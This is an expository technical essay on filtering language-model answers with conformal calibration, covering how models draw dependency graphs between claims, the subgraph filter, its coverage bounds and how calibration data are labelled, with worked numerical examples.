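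Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, which had trouble returning a matrix of the right size. They rewrote the prompt to state the number of claims and spell out the format. The new prompt's small example matrix has each claim relying on the next one, which is backwards and may have made the prompt less effective. Llama still occasionally returned a graph with a cycle. The claims in a cycle are all ancestors of one another, so no ordering can put each of them after its premises. When this happened, the researchers discarded the graph and used the straight chain.

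Other prompts prevent cycles in advance. In *DAG-Math* (2025), the prompt requires every premise to have a lower number than the step that uses it. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model judges the steps two at a time, and only the earlier step can be the premise. Both rules work if the answer gives its reasons before its conclusions. But some answers open with a conclusion, such as "The rate is 7%", and then explain it. Both rules would leave that conclusion with no premises unless someone first put the claims into logical order.

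A prompt can also ask how sure the model is of each arrow. The prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) asks for a confidence between 0 and 1 and tells the model to leave out any dependency below 0.3. A fairly low cut-off might suit a filter, because including a doubtful arrow removes at most some true claims, while leaving it out could let the filter keep a claim without a premise it needs.

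### When either premise is enough

Suppose an answer about a triangle contains these claims:

- (a) Its sides are 3, 4 and 5.
- (b) Two of its angles add up to 90°.
- (c) So it has a right angle.

Either (a) or (b) is enough to establish (c). A filter should be able to keep (a) and (c) without (b), or (b) and (c) without (a), but should not keep (c) alone. No ordinary graph allows exactly this. The overlap of two ancestor-closed sets is also ancestor-closed, because any claim in the overlap has all its ancestors in both sets. The sets {a, c} and {b, c} overlap in {c}, so a graph that permits both also permits (c) alone.

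Whoever draws the graph therefore has to compromise. If arrows run to (c) from both premises, the filter deletes (c) whenever it deletes either premise. If the only arrow runs from (a), the filter deletes (c) along with (a) even when (b) survives. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge that there can be several ideal graphs for this reason, and that only a hypergraph could represent such a case uniquely. In a hypergraph, an arrow can start from a set of claims, so one arrow could run from {a} to (c) and another from {b} to (c). The filter would keep (c) if every claim in at least one arrow's starting set survived.

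In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) do use a hypergraph to study how models reason. For each step, they choose one minimal set of earlier steps that suffices to derive it, meaning that no step can be removed from the set. Because they choose only one set, their graphs don't record alternative derivations either. To record those, they would have to list every minimal set, and there could be many.

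Reasoning models often create this situation by checking their own work. Lee and colleagues found that models went back to verify a whole answer about six times per trace on average. When a second derivation reaches the same result, their scheme treats it as a separate step with its own premises and links it to the first with a "support" arrow. An ordinary graph could also treat the two derivations as separate steps. If the conclusion about the triangle appeared twice, once after each premise, the filter could drop one copy and keep the other.

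### How accurate the graphs are

Rubin-Toles and colleagues drew ideal graphs by hand for ten MATH answers and compared them with GPT-4o's graphs. The average edit distance was 1.8, or about two arrows. All ten GPT-4o graphs met both conditions even though some differed from the ideal, because the conditions allow extra arrows. For ten Llama graphs, the average distance was 10.7, and only four met both conditions.

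Ten graphs is a very small sample. If 26% of GPT-4o's graphs were faulty, ten good ones in a row would happen about 5% of the time, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. The check therefore rules out failure rates above about 26% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. It also used the first ten graphs, and short competition problems may be easier to graph. The researchers report that GPT-4o struggled with longer answers containing many claims.

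Rubin-Toles and colleagues also found that, on ten MATH examples, more claims survived with GPT-4o's graphs than with the ideal graphs, even though the ideal graphs have no needless arrows. They attribute this to the arrows between false claims in GPT-4o's graphs. Suppose an answer contains a false step with a risk score of 0.6 and a second false step, derived from the first, with a score of 0.2. A human ideal graph has no arrow between them, because neither follows from anything true, so the second step gets through any threshold above 0.2. In GPT-4o's graph, the second step can't get through without the first, so nothing false appears until the threshold passes 0.6. If many calibration answers are like this, the filter can use a looser threshold and keep more of every answer. The effect is plausible, but ten examples are too few to show how large it is.

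Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. They gave models a question and a partial solution, and asked which earlier steps the newest step relied on. A step's premises had to include everything needed to check it and nothing more. In the table, precision is the percentage of the model's arrows that were in the reference answer, and recall is the percentage of the reference arrows that the model found. GSM8K is a set of primary-school word problems.

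| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH precision | MATH recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 89 | 51 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81 | 98 | 70 | 97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67 | 64 | 56 | 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84 | 95 | 73 | 89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73 | 86 | 58 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 94 | 69 | 90 |

Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall the more important number, because a step can still be checked with an extra premise but not with one missing. Most of the models err toward listing too many premises. The reference answers came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, but when two of the researchers inspected 71 samples, they disagreed with its premises in only four, usually because it had listed too many.

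Llama 3.1 70B, which produced many invalid graphs for Rubin-Toles and colleagues, had the highest recall in this test. The tests differ in several ways, but the most likely explanation is that listing the premises of one step is much easier than filling in a whole matrix correctly. If so, asking for each step's premises separately would be an easy way to improve a filter.

Asking about one pair of steps at a time is slower and has mixed results. On correct GSM8K solutions, it raised GPT-4o's recall from 94% to 99% but lowered its precision from 89% to 75%. On solutions with planted errors, recall fell from 95% to 79%. Precision dropped partly because the models listed indirect premises, such as the premise of a premise. These make little difference when a filter keeps all ancestors anyway, so the pairwise method may suit filtering better than its precision suggests, at least when the solution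 is correct.

Scores for single arrows can also make whole graphs look better than they are. If a model finds each arrow with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all ten arrows of a short solution only 35% of the time. At 0.97 the figure is 74%. (Some misses are harmless. In the asymptotes example, losing the arrow from claim 2 to claim 4 changes nothing, because claim 2 still leads to claim 4 through claim 3.)

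*Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) reports results for whole graphs, with another language model as judge. GPT-4o split the reasoning into properly atomic claims 94% of the time, but its dependencies were valid only 74% of the time. The paper's explanation is that models sometimes skip transitive links in complex answers. If that means omitting a direct link between two claims already connected through an intermediate one, the omission does not harm a filter. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) even counts including such a link as a mistake, unless the later step uses the earlier one directly. Without an agreed standard for a correct graph, it is hard to say how many of the 26% judged invalid would harm a filter.

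### Long chains of reasoning

The solutions in these tests are short, but reasoning models write far more. QwQ, one of the open models Lee and colleagues studied, averaged 456 steps per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition. Each step in their graphs had 1.3 to 2 incoming arrows on average, so a trace of that length has about 600 to 900 arrows, out of roughly 100,000 possible pairs of steps.

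People can draw these graphs consistently. Pairs of annotators independently mapped 31 traces with about 2,100 steps in total, and their agreement on the arrows was 0.92 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Models did much worse on the same traces. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.65, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 0.58, GPT-5.1 at 0.57 and GPT-5 mini at 0.43. These scores somewhat understate how well models can draw the graph needed here, because a model had to choose the right one of 14 kinds of arrow as well as the right pair of steps. Newer models can probably do better.

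When a person corrected the models' graphs for another 30 traces, the F1 score between the original and corrected versions was 0.87. Lee and colleagues warn that this score probably overstates the models' accuracy, since someone editing a graph may leave in a questionable arrow that they would never have drawn themselves. Mapping all 1,260 traces in their main collection cost about $2,600, or roughly $2 each. By comparison, Rubin-Toles and colleagues put the cost of their entire procedure, including scoring, at under 10 cents per answer.

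Measuring how earlier steps influence a model does not reliably show which steps depend on which. Lee and colleagues hid one step from the model and measured how much its predictions for a later step changed. This did little better at finding the arrows in their graphs than guessing that each step depends on the ones nearest to it. Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they measured how much Qwen3-30B drew on earlier steps. About 18% of the influence of earlier steps on MATH, and 26% on questions that combine several facts, went beyond what a step's premises could explain. A filter needs the premises because the reader has only the text to go on.

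A good graph would also save the most content in long traces. Using their automatic graphs, Lee and colleagues estimate that 80% of the erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces have no path to the final answer, mostly because the model abandoned that line of thought. If the steps were treated as a straight chain, the filter would discard everything after the first of these errors, including the answer. With an accurate graph, it could remove the abandoned branch and keep the rest.

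## Calibrating a filter that keeps every premise of a kept claim

Rubin-Toles and colleagues use the term "subgraph filtering" for their method, which keeps every premise of a kept claim. It first removes the claims with high risk scores, then removes every claim that has lost an ancestor. Calibration has to include the second step because that step changes which false claims remain.

An invented example shows how this works. A cube-shaped tank has a base with a perimeter of 80 cm, and a tap delivers 30 litres in 15 minutes. How long does the tap take to fill three such tanks? A model answers in five claims:

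| Claim | Relies directly on | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each edge of the tank is 20 cm | nothing | 0.1 |
| 2. So the tank holds 8 litres | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3. The tap delivers 2 litres a minute | nothing | 0.2 |
| 4. So one tank takes 4 minutes to fill | 2 and 3 | 0.3 |
| 5. So three tanks take 15 minutes | 4 | 0.4 |

Claim 5 is false because three tanks take 12 minutes. Claim 2 is true but has the highest risk score, which might happen if few of the resampled answers mention the volume. Suppose the readers are schoolchildren who would not accept claim 4 without claim 2.

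### The candidate sets

The filter starts by building a short list of sets that it might return:

1. Take every claim's risk score as a candidate threshold, and add $-\infty$ so that the list includes the empty set.
2. For each threshold, select the claims whose risk is no higher than the threshold.
3. Go through the selected claims, premises before conclusions, and delete any claim that lacks an ancestor.
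4. Store the remaining claims together with the threshold.

For the tank answer, this gives:

| Threshold | Selected by risk alone | Left after deleting unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| $-\infty$ | none | none |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 0.3 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| 0.4 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3 |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

At a threshold of 0.3, claim 4 passes on its own risk score, but the filter deletes it because its premise, claim 2, does not pass. At 0.4, claim 5 also passes on its own score, but the filter deletes it for the same reason. At 0.5, claim 2 passes, so the filter keeps claims 2, 4 and 5.

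An answer with $N$ claims has at most $N+1$ candidate sets, and often fewer, because several thresholds can give the same set. The tank answer has four. The empty set counts as coherent, so the filter always has a safe output.

There is a shorter way to describe the same procedure. Give each claim an adjusted risk equal to the highest risk score among the claim and all its ancestors:

$$\rho^*(c) = \max\{\rho(u) : u = c \text{ or } u \text{ is an ancestor of } c\}.$$

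The candidate set at threshold $\tau$ then contains every claim with $\rho^*(c) \le \tau$. In the tank answer, the adjusted risks of claims 1 to 5 are 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* relies on the same equivalence, under which a claim stays only if it and all its ancestors pass the threshold.

An ancestor never has a higher adjusted risk than its descendants, so every candidate set is ancestor-closed. Raising the threshold can add claims but never remove any, so the sets are also nested.

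The list leaves out many ancestor-closed sets. The tank graph has eight, including {1, 2, 3, 4}, which contains every true claim and no false ones. The filter can't return this set because the risk scores rank claim 2, a true premise, as more doubtful than claim 5, a false conclusion, so any threshold loose enough to keep claim 2 also keeps claim 5. Rubin-Toles and colleagues suggest that future filters could also score sets outside this list.

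### The risk at which an answer fails

The next step is to find out how much risk each calibration answer can tolerate. Go through its candidate sets from smallest to largest until one is not coherently factual. The threshold of that set is the answer's failure point, $f$. If every set is coherent, $f = \infty$. Writing $U_\tau$ for the candidate set at threshold $\tau$, the formal definition is

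$$f = \sup\{t : U_\tau \text{ is coherently factual for every candidate threshold } \tau \le t\}.$$

Here a set counts as coherently factual only if every ordering that respects the arrows is coherent. The definition uses a supremum because the threshold at which the filter first fails does not satisfy the condition. In the tank answer, the sets {1} and {1, 3} are coherent and the full set is not, so $f = 0.5$. The condition fails at $t = 0.5$ but holds for any $t$ just below it.

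The claim-by-claim filter fails sooner on the same answer. Its failure point is 0.4 under independent factuality, because it lets in the false claim there, and 0.3 under coherent factuality, because claim 4 appears there without claim 2.

### Setting the threshold and filtering a new answer

From here the calibration is the same as Mohri and Hashimoto's, with $r_i = 1 - f_i$. The calibrated threshold is $\hat\tau = 1 - \hat q$, where $\hat q$ is again the $k$-th smallest of the $r_i$ and $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

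Suppose nine calibration answers have these failure points:

0.25, 0.45, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, $\infty$

For $\alpha = 0.2$, $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$. The values of $r$, from smallest to largest, are $-\infty$, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.75. The eighth is 0.55, so $\hat\tau = 0.45$.

One can also skip the subtraction and read the threshold straight off the failure points. It is the $m$-th smallest, where $m = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$ and the brackets mean rounding down. Here $m = 2$, and the second smallest failure point is 0.45. (If $m = 0$, the filter deletes everything.)

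For a new answer, the filter builds the candidate sets and returns the one with the largest threshold strictly below $\hat\tau$. This amounts to keeping every claim with $\rho^*(c) < \hat\tau$. The inequality must be strict because $\hat\tau$ is the failure point of some calibration answer, and a set that appears exactly at that point may be bad.

Suppose the new answer has the same graph and risk scores as the tank answer. With $\hat\tau = 0.45$, the results are:

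| Filter | Claims kept |
|---|---|
| Subgraph filter | 1, 3 |
| Claim-by-claim filter | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| Subgraph filter with a straight chain as its graph | 1 |

The claim-by-claim filter keeps the false claim 5 and leaves claim 4 without a premise. The straight chain treats claim 3 as relying on claim 2, so it deletes a true claim about the tap because of a doubtful one about the tank. (In practice each filter would have its own threshold, because each would have its own failure points. The table holds the threshold fixed to isolate the effect of the graph.)

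The subgraph filter's output is coherent but not very useful. It gives the size of the tank and the speed of the tap, but not how long even one tank takes.

The filter returns the kept claims in an order that puts each premise before the claims that depend on it. If the original answer already does this, the filter can leave the claims in their original order.

### Why a stricter standard need not shorten the answer

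The subgraph filter can keep claims that the claim-by-claim filter removes, even though it makes extra deletions to satisfy coherent factuality, which is stricter than independent factuality. In the slope problem, it kept a true step that the claim-by-claim filter had removed, and in the interest-rate problem, it kept the formula. This could not happen if both filters used the same risk scores and threshold, because the extra deletions could then only shrink the output.

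The thresholds differ because false claims often rely on doubtful premises. If the graph is valid and every true claim follows from its ancestors, a candidate set can go wrong only by including a false claim. The subgraph filter lets a false claim in when the threshold reaches its adjusted risk, while the claim-by-claim filter does so at its ordinary risk, which is never higher. So for every calibration answer,

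$$f_{\text{subgraph}} = \min_{c \text{ false}} \rho^*(c) \;\ge\; \min_{c \text{ false}} \rho(c) = f_{\text{claim-by-claim}}.$$

Requiring every premise never makes an answer fail at a stricter threshold, so the subgraph filter's calibrated threshold is at least as loose as it would be without that requirement. In the tank answer, the failure point rises from 0.4 to 0.5 because the filter can't keep the false claim until it also keeps claim 2.

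Suppose calibration gives the claim-by-claim filter a threshold of 0.4 and the subgraph filter a threshold of 0.5. A new answer has three true claims in a chain, with risks of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.2. The claim-by-claim filter removes the middle claim and leaves the conclusion without its premise, but the subgraph filter keeps all three. With the same thresholds on the tank answer, the claim-by-claim filter keeps claims 1, 3 and 4, but the subgraph filter keeps only 1 and 3.

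Which filter keeps more text therefore depends on the answers. The looser threshold helps when all of a claim's support is moderately safe, and the extra deletions hurt when a safe-looking claim relies on a doubtful one. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried a risk score that accounts for a claim's descendants, which can also keep a premise that would otherwise be deleted.

### Why enough answers are coherent

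Rubin-Toles and colleagues prove that the subgraph filter has the same two bounds as the claim-by-claim filter, but for coherent factuality:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the filtered answer is coherently factual}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The bounds need different assumptions. The lower one needs only exchangeability, and its proof has two steps.

The first step applies the ranking argument from the claim-by-claim filter to the new answer's failure point, $f_{n+1}$, which gives

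$$P(f_{n+1} \ge \hat\tau) = P(r_{n+1} \le \hat q) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

Ties can only increase this probability.

The second step uses the definition of the failure point $f_{n+1}$, by which every candidate set with a threshold below $f_{n+1}$ is coherently factual. If $f_{n+1} \ge \hat\tau$, the filter returns a candidate set whose threshold is below $\hat\tau$ and therefore below $f_{n+1}$, so the output is coherently factual and the lower bound holds.

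Neither step assumes anything about the graph. The lower bound would hold even if the arrows were random, because a bad graph also produces incoherent sets during calibration. Those sets lower the failure points, and the threshold becomes stricter to compensate. If the tank graph had no arrows at all, for example, the candidate set at 0.3 would be {1, 3, 4}. A person reading it would mark it as incoherent, and the failure point would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The user would still have the guarantee but would lose more text. (This assumes that someone reads the candidate sets during calibration. Labels computed from the graph would not reveal its mistakes.)

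The failure point depends on how the answer was split into claims, on the risk scores and on the graph. For failure points to be exchangeable, the same process must produce all three for calibration answers and new ones. If people drew the graphs for the calibration answers and GPT-4o drew them for new answers, the failure points would not be exchangeable and the lower bound could fail. Switching to a newer model to draw the graphs would also require recalibrating.

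### Why the filter is not much too strict

Proving the upper bound requires showing the reverse of the second step above, namely that the output is not coherent if $f_{n+1} < \hat\tau$.

1. Let $U_{\text{bad}}$ be the first candidate set that is not coherently factual. Its threshold is $f_{n+1}$, which is below $\hat\tau$. The filter returns the candidate set with the largest threshold below $\hat\tau$, so it returns either $U_{\text{bad}}$ or a set from a higher threshold.
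2. Candidate sets are nested, so the output contains $U_{\text{bad}}$.
3. At least one ordering of $U_{\text{bad}}$ that respects the arrows is incoherent. Under condition 1 for a valid graph, if any ordering of an ancestor-closed set is coherent, then all the orderings that respect the arrows are. So $U_{\text{bad}}$ has no coherent ordering.
4. Under condition 2, adding claims to a set with no coherent ordering never produces one. The output contains $U_{\text{bad}}$, so it is incoherent.

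Together with the lower-bound argument, this means the output is coherent exactly when $f_{n+1} \ge \hat\tau$. If no two failure points are equal, this has probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

Nesting comes from the way the filter builds its sets, but steps 3 and 4 need a valid graph. For example, if we again remove the arrows from the tank graph and correct claim 5 to "12 minutes", the candidate set {1, 3, 4} at 0.3 is incoherent because claim 2 is missing, so the failure point is 0.3. But at 0.5, the filter adds claim 2 and the whole answer is coherent. With a calibrated threshold of 0.6, the filter would return a good answer that the calibration had classed as a failure. If this happens often, coverage can rise above the upper bound. Users would get more reliable answers than they asked for, but the filter would delete claims it could have kept.

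This is also why the failure point is the first threshold at which a set goes bad, rather than the last at which a set is good. With a faulty graph, a good set can come after a bad one, and the lower bound depends on the definition ignoring these later good sets.

### Ties and answers without errors

The upper bound also assumes that no two answers have the same failure point. As with the claim-by-claim filter, a little random noise can separate equal risk scores. However, answers in which every candidate set is coherent still tie, because their failure points are all infinite.

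Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore assume, for the upper bound, that every answer contains an error. Their proof uses this assumption to show that $U_{\text{bad}}$ exists, but it isn't needed there because a failure point below $\hat\tau$ is already finite. The assumption matters in the counting, because infinite failure points are tied with one another.

The harm from ties depends on where they fall. *Optimal Transport-based Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves a general version of the upper bound in which the excess is $n_{\text{ties}}/(n+1)$ instead of $1/(n+1)$, where $n_{\text{ties}}$ is the size of the largest group of equal scores. If 80% of the answers are free of errors, this permits an excess of about 80 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. But Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their proof that a tie matters only if it falls at the threshold, meaning that the new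 score equals both the $k$-th and the $(k+1)$-th smallest of all the scores.

For the subgraph filter, one can count the failures exactly. Suppose the graph is valid and the finite failure points are all different, and let $F$ be the number of answers with a finite failure point among all $n+1$. The new answer fails if its failure point is finite and among the $m$ smallest, so

$$P(\text{the filtered answer is not coherent}) = \frac{E[\min(F, m)]}{n+1}, \qquad m = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor.$$

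As long as $F$ is almost always at least $m$, the infinite values make no difference and the upper bound holds. If $F$ is usually smaller than $m$, the model makes fewer errors than the user is willing to accept, so the threshold tends to be infinite and the filter returns answers unchanged. Rubin-Toles and colleagues say less formally that the upper bound approximately holds if the share of answers with errors is greater than $\alpha$.

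*Differentiable Conformal Training* provides a realistic case, in which only 18.8% of the answers to 202 MATH problems by GPT-5 mini, a fairly small model from 2025, contained an error. With 199 calibration answers and a target of 90%, $m$ is 20 and $F$ would be around 38, so the upper bound holds. With a target of 70%, $m$ is 60. The filter would remove almost nothing, and coverage would be about 81%, well above the upper bound of 70.5%. The paper reports that its thresholds reach their maximum once $\alpha$ is about 0.19. As models improve, unfiltered answers will already meet more of the practical targets.

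### Filtering first and deleting unsupported claims afterwards

Someone who already has a calibrated claim-by-claim filter might prefer a simpler repair, which is to run that filter as usual and then delete any claim that has lost an ancestor. Rubin-Toles and colleagues call this post-hoc filtering. (The term can be confusing, because Wang and colleagues use "post-hoc" for any filter that runs after the model has finished its answer, which includes the subgraph filter.)

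The two methods return the same claims at a given threshold, but they set the threshold differently. Post-hoc filtering uses the claim-by-claim failure points, which don't reflect the later deletions.

Suppose a user wants 80% of answers to be free of faults, and the claim-by-claim filter leaves a false claim in 20 answers out of 100. In eight of those 20, every surviving false claim relies on something the filter has removed. Deleting the unsupported claims fixes these eight, leaving 88 answers free of false claims, so the threshold is now stricter than the 80% target requires. The subgraph filter counts failures after these deletions, so it can use a looser threshold that lets about 20 answers fail.

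The tank answer is one of these cases. At a threshold of 0.45, the claim-by-claim output contains claim 5, which is false, so its calibration counts the answer as a failure. But after the extra deletions, only claims 1 and 3 remain, and nothing is wrong with them.

Post-hoc filtering also has a weaker lower bound, because its calibration controls only false claims and relies on the graph to make the output coherent. If an arrow is missing from the graph, the filter can keep a claim without its premise, which the calibration doesn't account for. The subgraph filter uses the graph for the same deletions, but its lower bound holds even when the graph is faulty, as long as people judge the candidate sets themselves.

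### Calibration in experiments

Rubin-Toles and colleagues compared these methods on MATH and FELM, using GPT-4's answers and GPT-4o's graphs. They published the results mostly as curves, which they describe as follows:

| Method | MATH | FELM |
|---|---|---|
| Subgraph filter | Coverage within both bounds | Almost perfectly calibrated, with slight misses |
| Post-hoc filtering | Often above the target | Further from the target than the subgraph filter |
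| Claim-by-claim filter | Not calibrated for coherence | Closer, but below the lower bound at every error rate |

On MATH, the researchers set the threshold with labels computed from the graphs, then checked the outputs against people's judgements of whole sets of claims. This is a harder test than using the same kind of label twice, and passing it suggests that GPT-4o's graphs were good enough for these short problems. They report a calibration set of 50 examples, which would put the bounds only about two percentage points apart. For FELM they had no judgements of whole sets, and they suggest that this or mistakes in the graphs may explain the slight misses.

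The claim-by-claim filter did meet its target when the researchers judged its output by independent factuality.

Post-hoc filtering kept fewer claims than the subgraph filter at the same requested coverage, because it delivered more coverage than requested. When the two filters achieved the same coverage, they kept about the same number of claims. A user could compensate by requesting less coverage. But to know how much less, the user would have to use labelled answers to measure coverage after the deletions, and at that point it is easier to calibrate the subgraph filter.

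For the straight chain, Rubin-Toles and colleagues discuss only retention. The lower bound on coverage holds for any graph, so there is no theoretical reason for the chain to reduce coverage.

*Differentiable Conformal Training* puts numbers on the subgraph filter's coverage. It tests the filter as a baseline, with risk scores based on resampling, on its 202 MATH problems and on 710 FELM problems from four domains:

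| Target coverage (%) | Coverage on MATH (%) | Coverage on FELM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97.09 | 97.11 |
| 96 | 95.80 | 95.89 |
| 95 | 94.85 | 95.10 |
| 94 | 94.10 | 93.94 |
| 93 | 93.00 | 93.13 |
| 92 | 91.82 | 92.15 |
| 91 | 90.59 | 90.80 |
| 90 | 89.68 | 90.08 |

Coverage was below the target in eight of the 16 cases, but never by more than 0.41 percentage points. With 202 problems, a measured coverage of around 90% has a standard error of about two points, so misses of this size would be expected by chance. The results therefore fit the theory well, although the coverage figures are calculated on the assumption that the graphs are correct.

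At coverage targets of 98% and 99% on MATH, the estimated thresholds were so unstable that the method rejected every claim. The threshold depended on a handful of the worst answers because so few answers contained errors. At the same two targets on FELM, the subgraph filter's coverage was 98.08% and 99.19%.

Wang and colleagues' results give a rough indication of how far a claim-by-claim score can fall short of its coverage target. They adapted Mohri and Hashimoto's method to stop a model during generation and tested it on labels that take dependencies into account. At a 90% target, its coverage was 62% on MATH, 70% on GSM8K and 87% on general-knowledge questions. The shortfall may be larger or smaller for the filter that deletes claims from a finished answer, since that is a different method. On MATH, raising the target to 95% unexpectedly lowered coverage to 55%. Random variation between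 runs may account for some of this drop, but if the labels penalise missing premises, a stricter threshold can also lower coverage by removing more of the premises that the remaining claims need.

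## Labelling the calibration data and reading the guarantee

Calibration needs a failure point for every labelled answer, so someone has to judge which of the answer's candidate sets are coherent. Rubin-Toles and colleagues collected these judgements in two ways, which lead to different guarantees.

### Two kinds of label

An annotator assigns a direct label by reading a whole set of kept claims and deciding whether it is coherently factual, without looking at the graph. Rubin-Toles and colleagues call these labels gold. They call graph-based labels silver. For these, the annotator takes one claim at a time and asks whether it would be true if all its ancestors were true. If a claim has no ancestors, the annotator asks whether background knowledge supports it. A program then marks a set as good if it is ancestor-closed and none of its claims got a "no".

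A false step can get a "yes" to this question when one of its ancestors is false. In the slope problem, step 7 wrongly gives $q = -16.5$, and step 8 adds 8 to get $-8.5$. Step 8 is false, but it gets a "yes" because it would be true if step 7 were. That "yes" does no harm because any ancestor-closed set that contains step 8 also contains step 7, which gets a "no".

Wang and colleagues start from ordinary true-or-false labels instead, and *Differentiable Conformal Training* does the same. Two annotators with strong mathematical backgrounds checked the claims and arrows of its 202 MATH problems. Both questions give the same labels for ancestor-closed sets. If every claim in such a set gets a "yes", the claims without ancestors are true, so the claims that rely only on them are true, and so on through the whole set. Conversely, if every claim is true, each gets a "yes" because its ancestors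 are true. A good graph-based label therefore means only that all the claims are true and that no premise listed in the graph is missing.

### What the labels cost

Once the risk scores and the graph are fixed, the filter can return only nested candidate sets, of which there are at most $N+1$ for an answer with $N$ claims. The empty set needs no judgement, so an answer with eight claims needs at most eight direct labels. Graph-based labels would also require checking eight claims. The annotator can label the sets from smallest to largest and stop at the first bad one. Rubin-Toles and colleagues warn that the number of direct labels could grow exponentially with the number of claims, but that growth would come from labelling every subset (256 for eight claims), which the filter doesn't require.

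Direct labels are harder to reuse than judgements of single claims, which work with any risk score. A new score produces new candidate sets that someone has to read again, so it would be hard to train or compare scoring methods with direct labels alone. A sensible compromise is to use graph-based labels while choosing the score, then fix the score and collect direct labels for the final calibration. At 7.3 claims per answer, the average in *Differentiable Conformal Training*'s MATH data, 50 answers would need at most about 365 direct labels.

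### What a missing arrow does to the guarantee

The lower bound on coverage holds for any graph, but a filter with a faulty graph can still return a conclusion without its premise. This can happen because the bound applies to whatever test was used to label the calibration data. With direct labels, a person judges whether the text is coherent, while graph-based labelling relies on the graph to determine which premises a claim needs.

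Suppose the graph for the tank answer lacks the arrow from claim 2 (the tank holds 8 litres) to claim 4 (one tank takes 4 minutes to fill). The candidate sets and their labels are then:

| Threshold | Claims in the set | Direct label | Graph-based label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | good | good |
| 0.2 | 1, 3 | good | good |
| 0.3 | 1, 3, 4 | bad | good |
| 0.4 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | bad | bad |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | bad | bad |

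The failure point is 0.3 with direct labels but 0.4 with graph-based ones, because claim 4 is true and the graph lists no missing premise. If many calibration answers are like this, graph-based labels make the threshold too loose, and measuring coverage with the same kind of label won't reveal the problem.

The size of the problem is easy to bound. Let $\delta$ be the probability that a filtered answer passes the graph-based test but fails a direct reading. Then

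$$P(\text{the filtered answer is coherently factual}) \ge 1 - \alpha - \delta.$$

Estimating $\delta$ takes fairly little work, because someone only has to read the final output for each answer. If they find no such case among 100 new filtered answers, $\delta$ is below about 3% with 95% confidence.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues had both kinds of label for MATH, and coverage stayed within the bounds when they checked it with the direct labels. So $\delta$ was probably small for GPT-4o's graphs, although about 50 answers are too few to rule out a gap of a few points. When they repeated the experiment with Llama's graphs, they used graph-based labels for both calibration and checking. Only four of the ten Llama graphs they inspected were valid, so good coverage in that experiment is weak evidence that a reader would find the outputs coherent.

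For FELM, they had only graph-based labels, and they suggest that these labels or faulty graphs caused the slight misses. This explanation is doubtful if they used graph-based labels for both steps, because any mistakes in the graphs would affect both equally. Under graph-based labels, a candidate set is bad exactly when it contains a claim marked "no", so even the upper bound doesn't require a valid graph. Chance or tied scores seem more likely causes.

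Graph-based labels could detect missing arrows if the annotator applied a stricter test, checking whether each claim follows from its listed ancestors, the question and background knowledge alone. Claim 4 would then fail, because the tank's volume isn't among its listed ancestors. If additional true claims never undermine an inference (the superstring assumption), every set that passes this test is coherent, and the lower bound applies to coherence itself. But claim 4 would also count against sets that do contain claim 2, so the filter would delete more than necessary.

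This trade-off is more general. In *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, Bao, Min and colleagues (2026) study how to choose a set of options that are all safe, and mention filtering model-generated claims as a possible application. They prove, for two common ways of building the sets, that calibrating directly for safety never gives a smaller set than calibrating for a stronger condition that implies safety. By the same reasoning, direct labels should preserve more text than labels based on the stricter question.

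### Who decides what follows

Direct labels depend on who gives them. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge that their method's outputs are correct only by the annotator's notion of truth. If mathematicians label the calibration answers, the guarantee doesn't extend to what schoolchildren would judge correct.

Keeping premises reduces this disagreement between readers. With the claim-by-claim filter, the tank answer fails at 0.3 for a child who needs claim 2 to accept claim 4, but at 0.4 for an adult who can work out the volume. With the subgraph filter and the full graph, it fails at 0.5 for both, because no candidate set contains claim 4 without claim 2. The child and the adult could still disagree about a step the model skipped, which no filter can restore.

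If two annotators disagree, the cautious rule is to accept a set only when both accept it. Each answer's failure point is then the lower of the annotators' two failure points, which makes the threshold stricter. On average, at least $1-\alpha$ of filtered answers will satisfy both annotators.

Some researchers now use language models as labellers. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) reports that automated judgements of deducibility agree with experts' at a Cohen's kappa above 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is respectable, but a kappa of 0.7 can still leave a lot of disagreement. If half the claims are deducible, the model and the expert agree on 85% of all claims. If their disagreements were also independent across claims, they would agree on every claim in only about a third of seven-claim answers.

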